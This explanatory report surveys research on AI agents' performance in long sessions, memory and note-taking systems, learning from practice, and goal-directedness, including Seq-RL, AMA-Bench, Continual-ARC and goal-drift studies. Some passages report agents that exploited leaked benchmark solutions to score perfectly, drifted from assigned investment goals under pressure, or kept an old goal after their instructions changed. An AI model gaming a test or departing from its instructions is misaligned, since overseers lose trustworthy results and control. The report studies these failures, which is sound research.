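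An average success rate can stay the same despite such a change. Suppose an agent tries two tasks three times each. If it always solves the first and never the second, it succeeds in half its attempts, and its user knows which task to give it. If it solves the first twice and the second once, its average is the same, but the user can't rely on it for either task.

The agents also put in less effort, producing 20–60% less output per task than after a fresh start. On the phone tasks, the drop began with the second task, long before the context window was full. Part of the drop was sensible, because an agent that already knows a project does not have to reread every file. But the agents also reused work without checking it. One wrote a script that fetched contacts ten at a time and stopped at 130, then used it again in later tasks. Runs with fixed limits like this succeeded 77.2% of the time,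 compared with 86.7% for runs whose scripts checked that they had fetched everything. Other differences between the two groups may explain part of the gap.

In the software sessions, all three models did worse when Froger and colleagues let them keep up to about 900,000 tokens of history than when they had a 200,000-token window and regular summaries. On the phone tasks, agents with a very small window had trouble because they kept losing information they needed.

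Resets can also hide a fault in the benchmark. In a trial run that the researchers excluded from their results, a configuration mistake gave the agents access to the official solutions. The agents discovered this during the first tasks and had a 100% success rate by the third. The problem never appeared when each task started afresh, because every reset erased what the agent had learned.

*LongDS-Bench* (2026) found that starting afresh can also help an agent in long data-analysis tasks. The researchers reset the working environment once partway through a task and compared the later answers with those from an uninterrupted run. The reset improved results on tasks where the uninterrupted agent had been doing badly and worsened them where it had been doing well. It may have cleared away accumulated errors in the first case and useful work in the second. But some of the pattern may be chance,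 because tasks selected for unusually bad results tend to go better on a second attempt regardless of what the researchers change.

Froger and colleagues then tried to train the weakness away. Their method, Seq-RL, gives a model a saved session of about 100,000 tokens, complete with earlier mistakes, and has it continue with six more tasks. If rᵢ is the score on task i, the reward for the model's work on that task is

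Rᵢ = 0.85 rᵢ + 0.15 × (average score on the later tasks)

The last task counts only its own score. The second term rewards the model for leaving behind notes and files that help it later.

They tested this on Muse Glimmer-30B, a small Meta model that did much worse in long sessions than the three larger models. It solved 45.8% of the software tasks after a fresh start but only 25.6% in long sessions. Ordinary reinforcement learning on separate tasks left its long-session score at 24.4%, while Seq-RL raised it to 42.0%. The training used only phone tasks, so some of what the model learned about working in long sessions also applied to software.

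Most of the improvement came from practising with a long history. A version that trained on single tasks after the same saved sessions reached 41.3%, but needed considerably more output. The reward for helping later tasks added little. Froger and colleagues tried the method on only one model. Their tasks also did not depend on one another, whereas a personal assistant may have to act in June on a promise it made in March.

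## Experiments on memory and on learning from practice

An agent gets better with practice only if it learns something useful from earlier tasks, remembers it and applies it. To find out which of these steps agents fail at, researchers keep an agent's notes or weights from one task to the next and compare the agent with a copy that starts each task afresh.

### How agents store information

A language model can draw only on its weights and the text in its context window. Most methods of giving an agent memory leave the weights unchanged and change what the harness puts into the window.

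Compaction keeps a long session going, but information outlasts the session only if the agent stores it outside the window. In November, Anthropic published *The components of agent memory* (2026), a study of how agents do this. According to 机器之心's *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026), a detailed account in Chinese, the study uses "memory" only for knowledge that an agent gains from experience and keeps between sessions, so compaction doesn't count.

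The simplest method is to let the model write files. Anthropic's *Memory tool* gives Claude a directory in which it can create, read, update and delete files. Claude opens a file only when it needs it, so unopened files take up no room in the context window.

A harness can also store complete transcripts and search them. A keyword search finds records that share words with the query. A similarity search turns each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. It then ranks every stored record m by the cosine of the angle between its vector and that of the query q:

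sim(q, m) = (q · m) / (|q| |m|)

This kind of search can match "preserves" with "jam". It can also return a dozen notes about jam and miss the one the agent needs, because the notes closest in meaning to a query aren't always the most useful.

Between sessions, an agent can reread its transcripts, correct its notes and reorganise them. Developers call this *dreaming*, after human sleep. During sleep, the hippocampus, a part of the brain that captures new experiences, replays some of them so that they become lasting knowledge. The comparison is loose, and 박정환 (2026) points out in *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기*, a Korean account of the Anthropic study, that none of the experiments show agents remembering the way a brain does.

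Dreaming can produce a wiki, a set of linked pages on different subjects. It can also move the most useful lines into a short file that the harness loads at the start of every session, so the agent doesn't have to search for them. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its main memory file. Everything loaded from that file takes up space in every session, and agents follow long instruction files less reliably.

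The alternative is to train the model further and change its weights. A cheap way to do this is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves a large table of weights W as it is and learns a small correction to it:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, B and A together contain only about 131,000. The model can use what it learns this way without searching for it. But nobody can open the weights and edit an individual fact, and training on new tasks can damage skills the model already had.

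### One fact, from writing to deletion

Suppose the agent running the shop reads in an email on 3 March that the jam supplier delivers on Tuesdays. It has to decide whether to write this down without knowing whether anyone will ask about it. A good note would include the source and date so that the agent can check it later.

A week later, in a new session, a customer asks when the jam will be back. The agent can answer from its notes only if it searches them and the search finds the right line.

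In June the supplier switches to Thursdays. An append-only memory adds a second line and keeps the first, so a search may return either. A memory that overwrites old entries avoids this if the agent recognises that both lines are about the same thing. The agent may also have based other rules on the old fact, such as checking the jam shelf every Monday, and those need correcting too.

In September the shop changes supplier and the agent deletes the line. If an old transcript or a wiki page still contains the fact, the next round of dreaming could bring it back. This is easier to prevent if the system records where each note came from. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes a log that shows which agent and session each memory came from. If the shop had trained the fact into the model's weights, the owner would have no line to delete and would have to retrain the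 model or go back to an earlier copy.

Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AMA-Bench*, write the process as three functions:

m = Build(h),  c = Retrieve(m, q),  a ~ π(a | q, c)

Build turns the history h into a stored memory m, correcting or deleting entries where needed. Retrieve selects the part c of that memory that is relevant to the present question q. The policy π then chooses an action a using only q and c. A stored fact can affect the agent's decision only if all three steps work. If each works 80% of the time, independently of the others, a fact the agent needs will affect its decision only about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51).

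### What memory systems lose

AMA-Bench tests how well agents can answer questions about their own history. Zhao and colleagues collected logs of agents browsing websites, editing code, querying databases, playing games and doing other tasks, and wrote 12 questions about each log, 2,496 in all. Some are about when something happened, and others are about what an action depended on or an object's current state.

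The obvious method is to give the model the entire log. Qwen3-32B, an open model from 2025, answered 51.8% of the questions correctly this way. It did worse with each of 13 existing search and memory systems, which store the log in a processed form and return the parts that seem relevant. The best of these, MemoRAG, reached 46.1%, and the worst, Mem1, reached 12.3%.

To find out where the information was lost, Zhao and colleagues further tested four of the systems in BabyAI, a simple simulated world of rooms and objects. They first gave the model exactly the passages of the log that contained the answer, then the same passages as each system had stored them. Finally, they made each system find the passages itself.

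| System | Correct passages, original text | Correct passages, as stored | Complete system |
|---|---|---|---|
| HippoRAG2 | 46% | 37% | 21% |
| Mem1 | 46% | 29% | 20% |
| A-Mem | 46% | 29% | 24% |
| MemoryBank | 46% | 27% | 26% |

MemoryBank loses 19 points in storage and one in retrieval. HippoRAG2 stores the log better but loses 16 points because it fails to retrieve the right passages. The largest loss comes from the model's errors in answering, since it got more than half the questions wrong even when given the right evidence.

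Zhao and colleagues attribute the storage losses to compression designed for conversation. People repeat themselves, so a summary of a chat can drop many words and keep the meaning, but nearly every line in a log of commands and results may matter later. Their system, AMA-Agent, instead records which events caused which others. When a similarity search returns too little, the agent can follow those links or write a small script to search for exact words. AMA-Agent scored 57.2% with Qwen3-32B, higher than reading the entire log. The score fell to 43% without the record of causes and to 44% without the extra search tools.

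They conclude that memory design matters much more than the model, because moving from an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to a 32-billion-parameter one added less than four points on average. That comparison covers only two rather weak models from one family. GPT-5.2 scored 72.3% by reading the complete logs, about 20 points more than Qwen3-32B, so a stronger model also helps a great deal.

The real logs averaged 57,000 tokens, which fits easily into a current context window and favours the plain method of reading everything. On artificial logs of up to 128,000 tokens, that method became much less accurate beyond 32,000, while AMA-Agent did not. The log of a year's work in a shop would not fit into any window. But AMA-Bench tests memory only within a single episode, so it cannot show how these systems would do over a year.

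### What to write down

Anthropic tested a different skill, choosing what to keep, by giving models a folder for notes while they played *Pokémon Red*. After about 10,000 steps, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had written 413 files in 225 folders and won one badge. Claude Fable 5 had nine files in two folders, plus one file in the top-level folder, and had won four badges.

According to 机器之心, the older model wrote a file for every battle, every item and every character it met. Much of this soon went out of date because the state of the game kept changing, and the model spent more and more of its effort reading notes instead of playing. Around step 10,000, it began its fourth "master" folder. In the next 17 steps, it created six files, deleted nine and did not move in the game.

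Fable 5 left out of its notes anything the screen would show, such as its money or position. Its top file contained the current goal, plans for coming battles and its own rules for using the notes. The other files covered routes and discoveries about how the game works. For example, after seven failed attempts to catch a Magikarp, one of the easiest Pokémon to catch, it changed the timing of its button presses, succeeded at once and noted the trick. Claude Opus 5.5 kept a similarly small set of notes and finished the game.

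These results don't isolate the effect of memory, because Fable 5 is a much stronger model than Claude 3.7 Sonnet in every respect and would probably have got further even without notes. To isolate that effect, researchers need to run the same model with and without memory. Anthropic did this in another game, *Slay the Spire*. According to the company's announcement of Fable 5, quoted on the blog monkfrom.earth, file-based memory improved that model's performance three times as much as it improved Opus 4.8's. This supports the idea that stronger models make better use of the same folder, though the ratio doesn't show how much either model gained.

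Storing everything and searching it later would avoid the need to choose what to keep, but it may not help much. A software developer who writes as theahura (2026), in *Agentics*, found that letting agents search the transcripts of earlier sessions had no benefit on programming tasks, as long as they had other sources of context. The post describes experience rather than a controlled experiment, but the finding went against the interests of theahura's company, which had built a product around the idea. Programming may also be an unusual case, because the code preserves most of what the earlier sessions achieved.

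### Notes that are wrong

In one of the *Pokémon* runs, Claude lost progress because of a single wrong note. To cross Mt. Moon, the player enters a cave in the west and leaves it in the east. A ledge near the entrance drops the player back onto the road it came from, and the player can't climb back up. Claude used a nearby Pokémon Center as a landmark, but at some point it wrote down that the building was on the eastern side. Thinking it had already crossed the mountain, it walked off the ledge.

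Claude did not question the note. It decided that it had gone too far west on the correct side of the mountain, and it ended up back on the earlier road three times. After the third time, it wrote that it should stop. When the harness prompted it to continue, it retreated to the previous town. It never reached Cerulean City, the next destination.

Anthropic's researchers then took the folder with the bad note and ran dreaming on it. Claude compared its notes with the transcripts, found the mistake and rewrote the note. With the corrected folder, it walked back to Mt. Moon and reached Cerulean City. This is a cleaner comparison than the one between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Fable 5, because the main difference was the note. But this is only one example, and the researchers knew there was an error to find. Dreaming could correct the error only because the transcripts contained the correct information.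 If an agent misreads an email and stores only its summary, rereading the summary won't reveal the mistake.

A note can also be correct when the agent writes it and become false later, like the jam supplier's delivery day. *Your AI Agent Remembers Everything. That's the Problem* (Bronsdon, 2026) reports on TEPA, a test in which facts change after the agent has learned them. In the full-reversal version, an agent with no memory scored 0.309 and an agent with append-only memory scored 0.210, so keeping old notes lowered the score by about a third.

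A memory in which the latest entry replaces earlier ones also scored 0.210. Overwriting can work only after the agent has noticed the change and written down the new fact, because until then the old entry is still the latest. TEPA's full reversal is deliberately severe. In most jobs, a few facts change each month while the rest stay true, so the accurate notes may help more than the outdated ones hurt.

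Bronsdon also cites a survey of 435 papers on agents that run continuously, which found that researchers pay more attention to accumulating and retrieving information than to correcting or discarding it.

### What reorganising adds

Anthropic's largest experiment on dreaming used the internal documents of Stainless, a software company it had bought. The collection had about 350,000 files containing 420 million tokens, hundreds of times what fits in a context window. The researchers wrote 25 questions about the documents and had Claude Opus 5 build a wiki over up to 128 sessions. In each session, agents explored files, wrote or corrected pages, merged duplicates and checked statements against the originals.

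When Claude could consult only the wiki, its answers met 13% of the grading criteria after two sessions of dreaming and 48% after 128. Searching the original files without a wiki still did better, at 53%. Using both gave 61% and saved about 20,000 tokens per question. That saving does not count the tokens used in the 128 sessions, so a wiki of this kind reduces total token use only if people ask a lot of questions. The eight-point gain from adding the wiki to file search is also not very precise, because the test had only 25 questions.

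The wiki's benefit depended on the type of question. On 24 questions about company mergers, most of which required information from several documents, Claude scored 87% with the wiki and 73% with search alone. In another legal task, where a single document usually contained the answer, the wiki made no clear difference. In a third, Claude turned 10 documents into a 68-page wiki 1.77 times as long as the originals, so it did not condense them.

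Reorganising can also lose information. While preparing for a task about company contracts, several agents wrote to the same table of contract terms in a wiki and overwrote one another's entries. A legal brief based on this wiki covered only 41 of the 57 facts the graders were looking for. The researchers had Claude study the failure and rewrite its own instructions for building the wiki. Under the new instructions, a single agent wrote a separate page for each contract and quoted the terms word for word, and the brief covered more of the facts.

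### Thirty games without improvement

Experience includes skill as well as remembered facts. A shopkeeper, for example, gets better at pricing and at dealing with suppliers, often without being able to say what has changed. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) tested whether agents improve in this way by having them play *Earthborne Rangers* repeatedly.

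*Earthborne Rangers* is a card game about exploring a wilderness. Epoch chose it because models are unlikely to have learned such an obscure game in training, and because it involves almost no spatial reasoning. The part used in the test, EBR-bench, takes a person two to four hours to play and has 21 objectives. Each agent got the rulebook, a database of the cards and a map, and played 10 or 30 times. Epoch encouraged the agents to take notes and told them that only their scores in the last 20% of the games would count, which gave them a reason to experiment in the earlier games.

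The three models in the 30-game test, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, did not get better with practice, and all stayed far below the 20 objectives an experienced human player had achieved. That baseline comes from one person's account of a recent game. Mastering the game can take a person dozens of attempts, so a fairer comparison would be with a beginner's progress over 30 games. Epoch guesses that most beginners would score between 0 and 8 in their first game, and expects that the models start out better than many of them.

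The agents got stuck because they tended to rush towards objectives without first dealing with the animals and obstacles that were damaging them. Damage in this game, known as fatigue, removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck runs out. An expert takes about 0.6 points of fatigue per round and can play for about 15 rounds a day. Random play leads to 3.5 points and about 5 rounds. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 took 2.1 points and lasted fewer than 8 rounds.

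They also experimented very little. Before each game, the player builds a deck, and the best decks can score perhaps twice as much as the worst. The main choices allow 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 basic types of deck, but each model used one type in at least half of its practice games, and some models never tried another. The older models GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.1 tried four to five times as many decks as Opus 4.8. An agent can't take notes on how a deck performs if it never plays it, so part of this failure comes from too little experimentation rather than poor memory.

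Epoch AI then gave the models a strategy guide with all the advice an experienced player could think of. They achieved only 2 to 3.5 more objectives than in the ten-game version without it. The guide should have helped more if the models had failed only because their own notes were poor. Epoch has since written a guide with step-by-step instructions, which produced a larger improvement. The models could evidently follow a procedure but had difficulty turning general advice into good moves.

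Epoch also tried more capable harnesses and let the agents run code, but saw no significant improvement. It describes those trials as ad hoc. The tests predate GPT-6 Astra, which learned the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 when its harness preserved its reasoning between moves. In those games, a player sees the effect of an action at once, whereas in *Earthborne Rangers* the harm from a badly chosen deck appears only over hours of play, mixed with the effects of hundreds of other decisions.

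### Learning from corrected answers

Agents do much better when they get clear feedback and can reuse what they learn straight away. In a task from Continual Learning Bench 1.0, which Anthropic used in its November study, an agent answers a series of questions by querying a database. After each answer it sees the correct one and can write a note. Every question starts a new session, so the notes are all that the agent carries over. 박정환 gives the average scores:

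| Model | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.564 | about 0.82 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.644 | 0.833 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.655 | 0.838 |

These gains are large, and each is measured by comparing the same model with and without its notes. The newest models gained less than Opus 5 because they started with higher scores and ended with about the same score as it did.

The notes changed from one model to the next. Claude Sonnet 4.6 left scattered files of untested guesses about why it had gone wrong. Opus 4.7 collected its notes into one document and began to mark which facts it had checked. Opus 5 was the first to complete all four steps of noting a failure, forming a hypothesis about the cause, testing it against the database, and writing down a rule for later questions with the evidence for it.

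Instructions helped the weaker models most. Sonnet 4.6 read its notes before answering less than half the time. When the researchers told it to read them first and to test its hypotheses, its score almost doubled. Much of its trouble had therefore been in retrieving notes and checking hypotheses rather than in writing notes. Sonnet 5 read its notes first about nine times in ten without being told. A detailed rule could harm stronger models. Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 lost most of the benefit of memory when told to record only failures, perhaps because a successful answer also confirms a useful rule.

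The database task is close to an ideal case for learning from notes, whereas a shop's agent rarely sees the right answer after each decision, and a real database changes. There is also some doubt about what the agents learned. *Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) points out that Continual Learning Bench and similar tests, such as AgentCL, draw on a fixed pool of questions that appear once or are repeated unchanged. When a question is repeated, these tests can't distinguish a remembered answer from a learned skill.

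### Paying for help: Continual-ARC

Lenton and colleagues therefore built a test that repeats the same kind of problem with new details. It uses the puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, the oldest of the three ARC tests. Each puzzle has a hidden rule that turns one coloured grid into another, for example by filling in every enclosed shape. A program can generate any number of new grids for the same rule, so an agent can't reuse an old answer, but once it has understood the rule it can solve every later grid immediately.

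The agent meets 25 rules over 200 grids, eight for each rule. It works on about four rules at a time, and a rule typically disappears for about 30 grids before it returns. For each grid, the agent can submit an answer and learn only whether it is right, or ask for a demonstration, which is another pair of grids that follow the rule. A wrong answer costs one point and so does a demonstration, with at most eight of each. If the agent never finds the answer, it pays the full 16 points:

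cost = wrong answers + demonstrations, if it solves the grid
cost = 16, if it does not

Suppose an agent solves one grid after two demonstrations and two wrong answers, and fails on another. It has used 4/16 = 25% of its budget on the first and 100% on the second, an average of 62.5%. An agent that learns should use less of its budget as familiar rules recur.

A strong model would spend little even without learning anything, so Lenton and colleagues compare each agent with the same agent after a complete reset before every grid. If U is the average share of the budget that the agent spends, U₀ is what it spends with resets, and U* is what it would spend with a perfect memory, then the share learned is

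L = (U₀ − U) / (U₀ − U*)

Perfect memory here means spending the usual amount the first time a rule appears and nothing on it afterwards. For example, if an agent spends 50% with resets and 30% with its notes, and would spend 10% with perfect memory, then L = (50 − 30) / (50 − 10) = 0.5, so it has learned half of what it could. L is negative if the agent spends more with its notes than with resets.

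After the 200 grids, the researchers stop the agent from learning and test it on new grids for the 25 familiar rules and on 100 rules it has never seen. They report the saving in these tests as a share of what the agent uses with resets, (U₀ − U) / U₀. The table gives the savings for two fairly small models, Qwen3.5-9B and GLM-5.3 Flash.

| What the agent keeps | Qwen, familiar rules | Qwen, unseen rules | GLM, familiar rules | GLM, unseen rules |
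|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own notes | −1% | −1% | 25% | 0% |
| Its own notes, with expert guidance | 3% | about 0% | 74% | 7% |
| Every demonstration it has paid for | 37% | −1% | 44% | −2% |
| A tested program for each rule | 65% | 3% | 81% | 5% |
| Changes to its weights | 57% | 29% | not tested | not tested |

In the third row, the software saves each demonstration and shows it again when the rule returns, with no judgement by the model. This still worked better than the notes that either model wrote on its own. The small savings on unseen rules in the first four rows could all be due to chance.

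### Where the notes failed

Lenton and colleagues read the stored notes to find out what had gone wrong. GLM had written good notes and kept a description of every rule. The failure was in retrieval by its harness, prime-agent, which showed the model only six entries at a time and chose them before the next rule was known. GLM received the right description on only 40 of the 154 occasions when a familiar rule returned.

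Other combinations of model and harness failed at an earlier step. With OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna in the same harness, a note survived the session only if the model marked it as global. The prompt explained this, but the model never marked any notes that way. A second harness, hermes-agent, loaded its notes every time, but they contained general advice that did not help with any particular puzzle. A third, OpenClaw, never moved anything into its long-term store. Lenton and colleagues had told the agents at the start of every session that puzzles would recur and that they would lose points for getting help.

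Lenton and colleagues then gave the agents expert guidance to write a program for each rule, check it against the demonstrations, store it and reuse it. With this guidance, GPT-6 Luna saved between 62% and 72% on familiar rules in the three harnesses. When it was asked only to store anything that might be useful, it saved 42% in prime-agent, and nothing that the researchers could distinguish from chance in the other two. So the model could store and reuse what it learned, but did not work out for itself what was worth storing.

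The weaker model, Qwen, failed at the last step. GLM played the whole series and left more than 100 notes and files for Qwen, which gained nothing measurable from them. Qwen saved 34% only when the researchers gave the expert guidance to both models, so that GLM wrote suitable programs and Qwen knew what to do with them. Epoch also found, with its strategy guide, that good notes are of limited value to an agent that can't use them.

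These results may understate what the harnesses can do. Some of prime-agent's built-in skills, including one for refining its notes, did not load in the experiments. The models were also much weaker than Opus 5.5, and the abstract puzzles are unlike the work the developers designed the harnesses for. The negative results agree with those from sessions without resets, where agents reused earlier work without checking it. However, the gains on Continual Learning Bench show that some stronger models can choose what to write down when the feedback is clear enough.

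### Training the weights

Lenton and colleagues found only one method that helped with unseen rules. They trained Qwen's weights with DAgger, an older technique for learning by imitation. As Qwen plays, GLM supplies its own reply at each point Qwen reaches, and training then makes Qwen's replies more like GLM's. Because the examples come from Qwen's own play, they include how to recover from its mistakes. The researchers stored the weight changes as a LoRA correction, which they updated between grids.

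After training, Qwen saved 29% on unseen rules. Part of this came from learning to operate the harness, which it had trouble operating at first. Before training, it solved 18 of the 100 unseen puzzles in the harness and 31 in a simple loop with no tools. Expert guidance raised its score in the harness to between 22 and 33. The trained version solved between 47 and 52, so it had also become better at the puzzles. All the rules combine the same basic operations, such as moving or recolouring a shape, and practising 25 rules seems to have made others easier.

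The saving on unseen rules rose to 40% when the agent served two users, each working on a different set of 25 rules, and was 39% with four users. This suggests one advantage an agent could have over a human clerk, who learns only from their own customers. Learning from several users also creates a privacy problem, because the agent could pass something it learned from one user to another. The benchmark does not measure how often that would happen.

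Qwen had a stronger model to copy at every step, however, so it did not learn all this from its own experience. The stronger model was following expert guidance that Qwen never saw. A company could use this method to pass a large model's skills to a cheap one, but the best agents have no better model to imitate. Lenton and colleagues also tried training Qwen without a teacher, by reinforcement learning from the right-or-wrong verdicts and by having it learn from its own improved answers, but neither method worked.

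## Experiments on goal-directedness

Researchers use "goal-directedness" for three different properties, and an agent can have any one of them without the others. Suppose a shop owner tells an agent to keep the shelves full as cheaply as possible. "Goal-directed" can mean that the agent does this well, comparing suppliers instead of accepting the first offer. It can also mean that the agent is still doing it months later, after hundreds of emails from people who want something else, or that it has aims the owner never gave it, such as keeping its job.

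The claim that agents cannot pursue goals over long periods is about effectiveness and persistence. A useful agent has to apply its abilities to the goal its owner set, and still be doing so months later. Goals that nobody assigned matter only for the strong form of the claim, that a true agent sets new goals from scratch.

### How well a goal predicts behaviour

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) takes its definition from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we may credit a system with goals when doing so helps us predict what it does. The paper's simplest example is a mouse in the middle of a small grid. Cheese appears to the mouse's left or right with equal probability, and the mouse moves left or right.

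Suppose the mouse moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. The hypothesis is that it wants the cheese, so getting it has a utility U of 1 and missing it a utility of −1. The hypothesis then gives each move the probability

π_β(a | s) = e^(βU(a, s)) / Σ e^(βU(a′, s))

Here s is the position of the cheese, a is the move, and the sum covers both possible moves. β measures the mouse's competence. At β = 0, both moves are equally likely, and as β grows, the predicted probability that the mouse will reach the cheese approaches 1. The formula describes the most random behaviour that achieves a given success rate, so the hypothesis assumes nothing about the mouse except its goal and its competence.

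Entropy is a measure of randomness, so MacDermott and colleagues call their score maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. It is the amount by which the hypothesis beats a random guess at predicting the mouse's moves, using whichever β predicts them best:

MEG = max_β E[ln π_β(a | s) − ln(1/n)]

The mouse has two available moves, so n = 2. The best β for this mouse is ln 2, which gives a predicted chance of moving towards the cheese of 2 / (2 + ½) = 0.8. The average log probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50, compared with ln ½ = −0.69 for a random guess. MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum, and one that moves at random scores 0. If an agent makes several decisions, MEG is the sum of the scores for each decision, so a longer run can supply more evidence of a goal.

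A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because a negative β predicts its moves perfectly. MEG therefore measures how strongly behaviour depends on an outcome, whether the agent seeks or avoids it.

MacDermott and colleagues also tried the measure in CliffWorld, a 4 × 10 grid in which an agent has to reach a goal without being blown off a cliff. MEG fell towards zero as they made the agent act at random more often. It also fell when they enlarged the goal from one square to several, even for an agent that played perfectly, because reaching an easier goal is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to reach it.

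The score depends on which outcomes the researchers consider. If they count "to take exactly these actions" as a possible goal, any predictable agent looks fully goal-directed, so MacDermott and colleagues think scoring a language model on the text it produces would reveal little. If researchers overlook the outcome an agent is pursuing, the score will be too low. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) criticises the definition and argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. That may be right for an unknown system whose goals we have to guess, but it is less of a problem for the shop, because the owner has already said which outcome counts.

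### Abilities that agents do not use

When researchers know an agent's goal, they can compare its moves with the best possible ones. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) does this with a language model in mazes described in text, where a standard search program finds the shortest route. But an agent that takes a wrong turn may still be pursuing the goal and lack the skill to find the best route.

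Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore compared each model with what its own skills should have allowed:

GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀)

R is the model's average result, R₀ is the result of acting at random, and R* is the result the model would get if it made full use of its abilities. Suppose the task is to build a tall tower, and random choices give 15 cm, the model's skills should give 17.5 cm, and it builds 16.5 cm on average. Then GD = (16.5 − 15) / (17.5 − 15) = 0.6. A model with weak skills can still score 1 if it uses them fully.

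The difficulty is finding R*. Everitt and colleagues used tasks that break down into smaller ones, and tested each part separately. In the simplest task, a model had three to five simulated blocks, each 5 to 10 cm high, and had to build the tallest tower it could from two of them. It could measure any block as often as it liked, but each measurement had a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. Averaging n measurements divides that error by √n, so for a 10 cm block it falls from 1 cm with one measurement to 0.25 cm with 16.

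In a separate test, the model only had to estimate the height of one block, and the researchers recorded its errors. They then simulated 10,000 attempts at the tower. In each, they added some of these errors to the true block heights, picked the two blocks that seemed tallest and recorded the tower's true height. R* is the average of those tower heights.

Another task was to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In a harder version, the model had to build the towers as well as name them. Meanwhile, the software replaced 20% of the model's actions with random ones and sometimes inserted a Wikipedia passage as a distraction. The last task combined all of this with the noisy measurements.

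None of the eight models clearly made full use of its abilities on the tasks that required measuring. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and then continued without doing so.

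Skill and goal-directedness did not go together. GPT-4o was almost perfect at building the towers it was told to build, but did no better than other models when it also had to decide what to build. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all the tasks, and mostly in the same order when Everitt and colleagues measured how persistently each one rebuilt a tower that kept falling. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, and telling it that its answer did not matter made them worse. But encouragement did not close the gap between its performance and its ability.

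A low score may also reflect a model's training rather than weak goal-directedness. Developers often train models to finish quickly and keep their answers short, and a model trained this way may skip a fifth measurement to save time. Everitt and colleagues left out models that reason before answering, because these often invented the results of their own actions.

All eight models are now obsolete, but newer agents also leave resources unused. In Kirgis and colleagues' research trials, the agents running Claude Opus 4.8 stopped with more than half of their budget unspent, and Froger and colleagues found that agents put in less work per task in long sessions. Neither study measured the agents' individual skills, so it is unclear how much of the shortfall came from unused ability.

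### Keeping a goal under pressure

In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) studied persistence by having models manage the portfolio of an imaginary investment firm, Apex Capital. They instructed each model either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio, and the shares that served one goal did not serve the other. Each step was one quarter, in which the model read the news and its email and then bought or sold shares.

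The pressure came from the news and emails. An agent with the emissions goal might read that competitors were making more money, or get an email from a pension trustee who needed better returns. None of the messages contained a direct instruction to change its goal. Arike and colleagues measured drift as the fall in the percentage of the budget that the agent put into stocks that fit its goal, compared with a run without pressure. A fall from 80% to 60% would give a drift score of 0.2.

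All four models drifted when the instructions simply stated the goal. Scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 when the goal was low emissions and from 0.51 to 0.93 when it was profit. Adding that this was the agent's "one and only goal" almost eliminated the drift. Some of the original drift may therefore have been a reasonable response to vague instructions, since a human fund manager might also change strategy if clients kept complaining.

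In a harder version, the agent's instructions were to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size and then return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted after only 16 quarters of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares in 240 runs, even after 64 quarters and more than 90,000 tokens, though in the hardest runs it was slightly slow to sell those it already held. The other models also drifted more by failing to sell old shares than by buying new ones.

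Arike and colleagues then tested why this happened. They replaced the profit-seeking phase with a single repeated token of the same total length, and most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the instructions was not the main cause. When they replaced the agent's past replies with nonsense, drift increased with the number of nonsense replies. This suggests that the models were copying the pattern of their earlier behaviour, although most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

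### Newer models and inherited drift

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models and slightly clearer instructions. GPT-5.1, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B kept to the profit goal with only minor fluctuations over 30 quarters of pressure to lower emissions. GPT-4o mini, included for comparison, still drifted, so the clearer instructions cannot explain the whole improvement.

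But the newer models could inherit drift. Menon and colleagues gave them the record of a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted for 30 quarters, and had them continue it for another ten quarters. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning switched on usually identified the correct goal but did not fully return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini recovered consistently.

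When the record also contained a change of goal after 32 quarters, GPT-5.1 was the only model that consistently recovered. Most of the others invested new money correctly but kept the old, unsuitable shares. An owner who looked only at an agent's latest purchases would miss this kind of drift.

Some agents also failed in the opposite way, by persisting with a goal after it had been replaced. In another test, the researchers rewrote the agent's instructions after 15 quarters, telling it to minimise emissions instead of maximising profits. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning kept pursuing profit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning switched goals without difficulty.

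Inherited drift was much weaker in a simulated emergency room, where the agent was instructed to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones while messages urged it to treat the sickest first. Most models returned to their instructions after taking over a drifting run. The reason is uncertain, because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio and the runs also differed in length. An agent that doesn't drift in this test makes sicker patients wait, so a low drift score is not always desirable.

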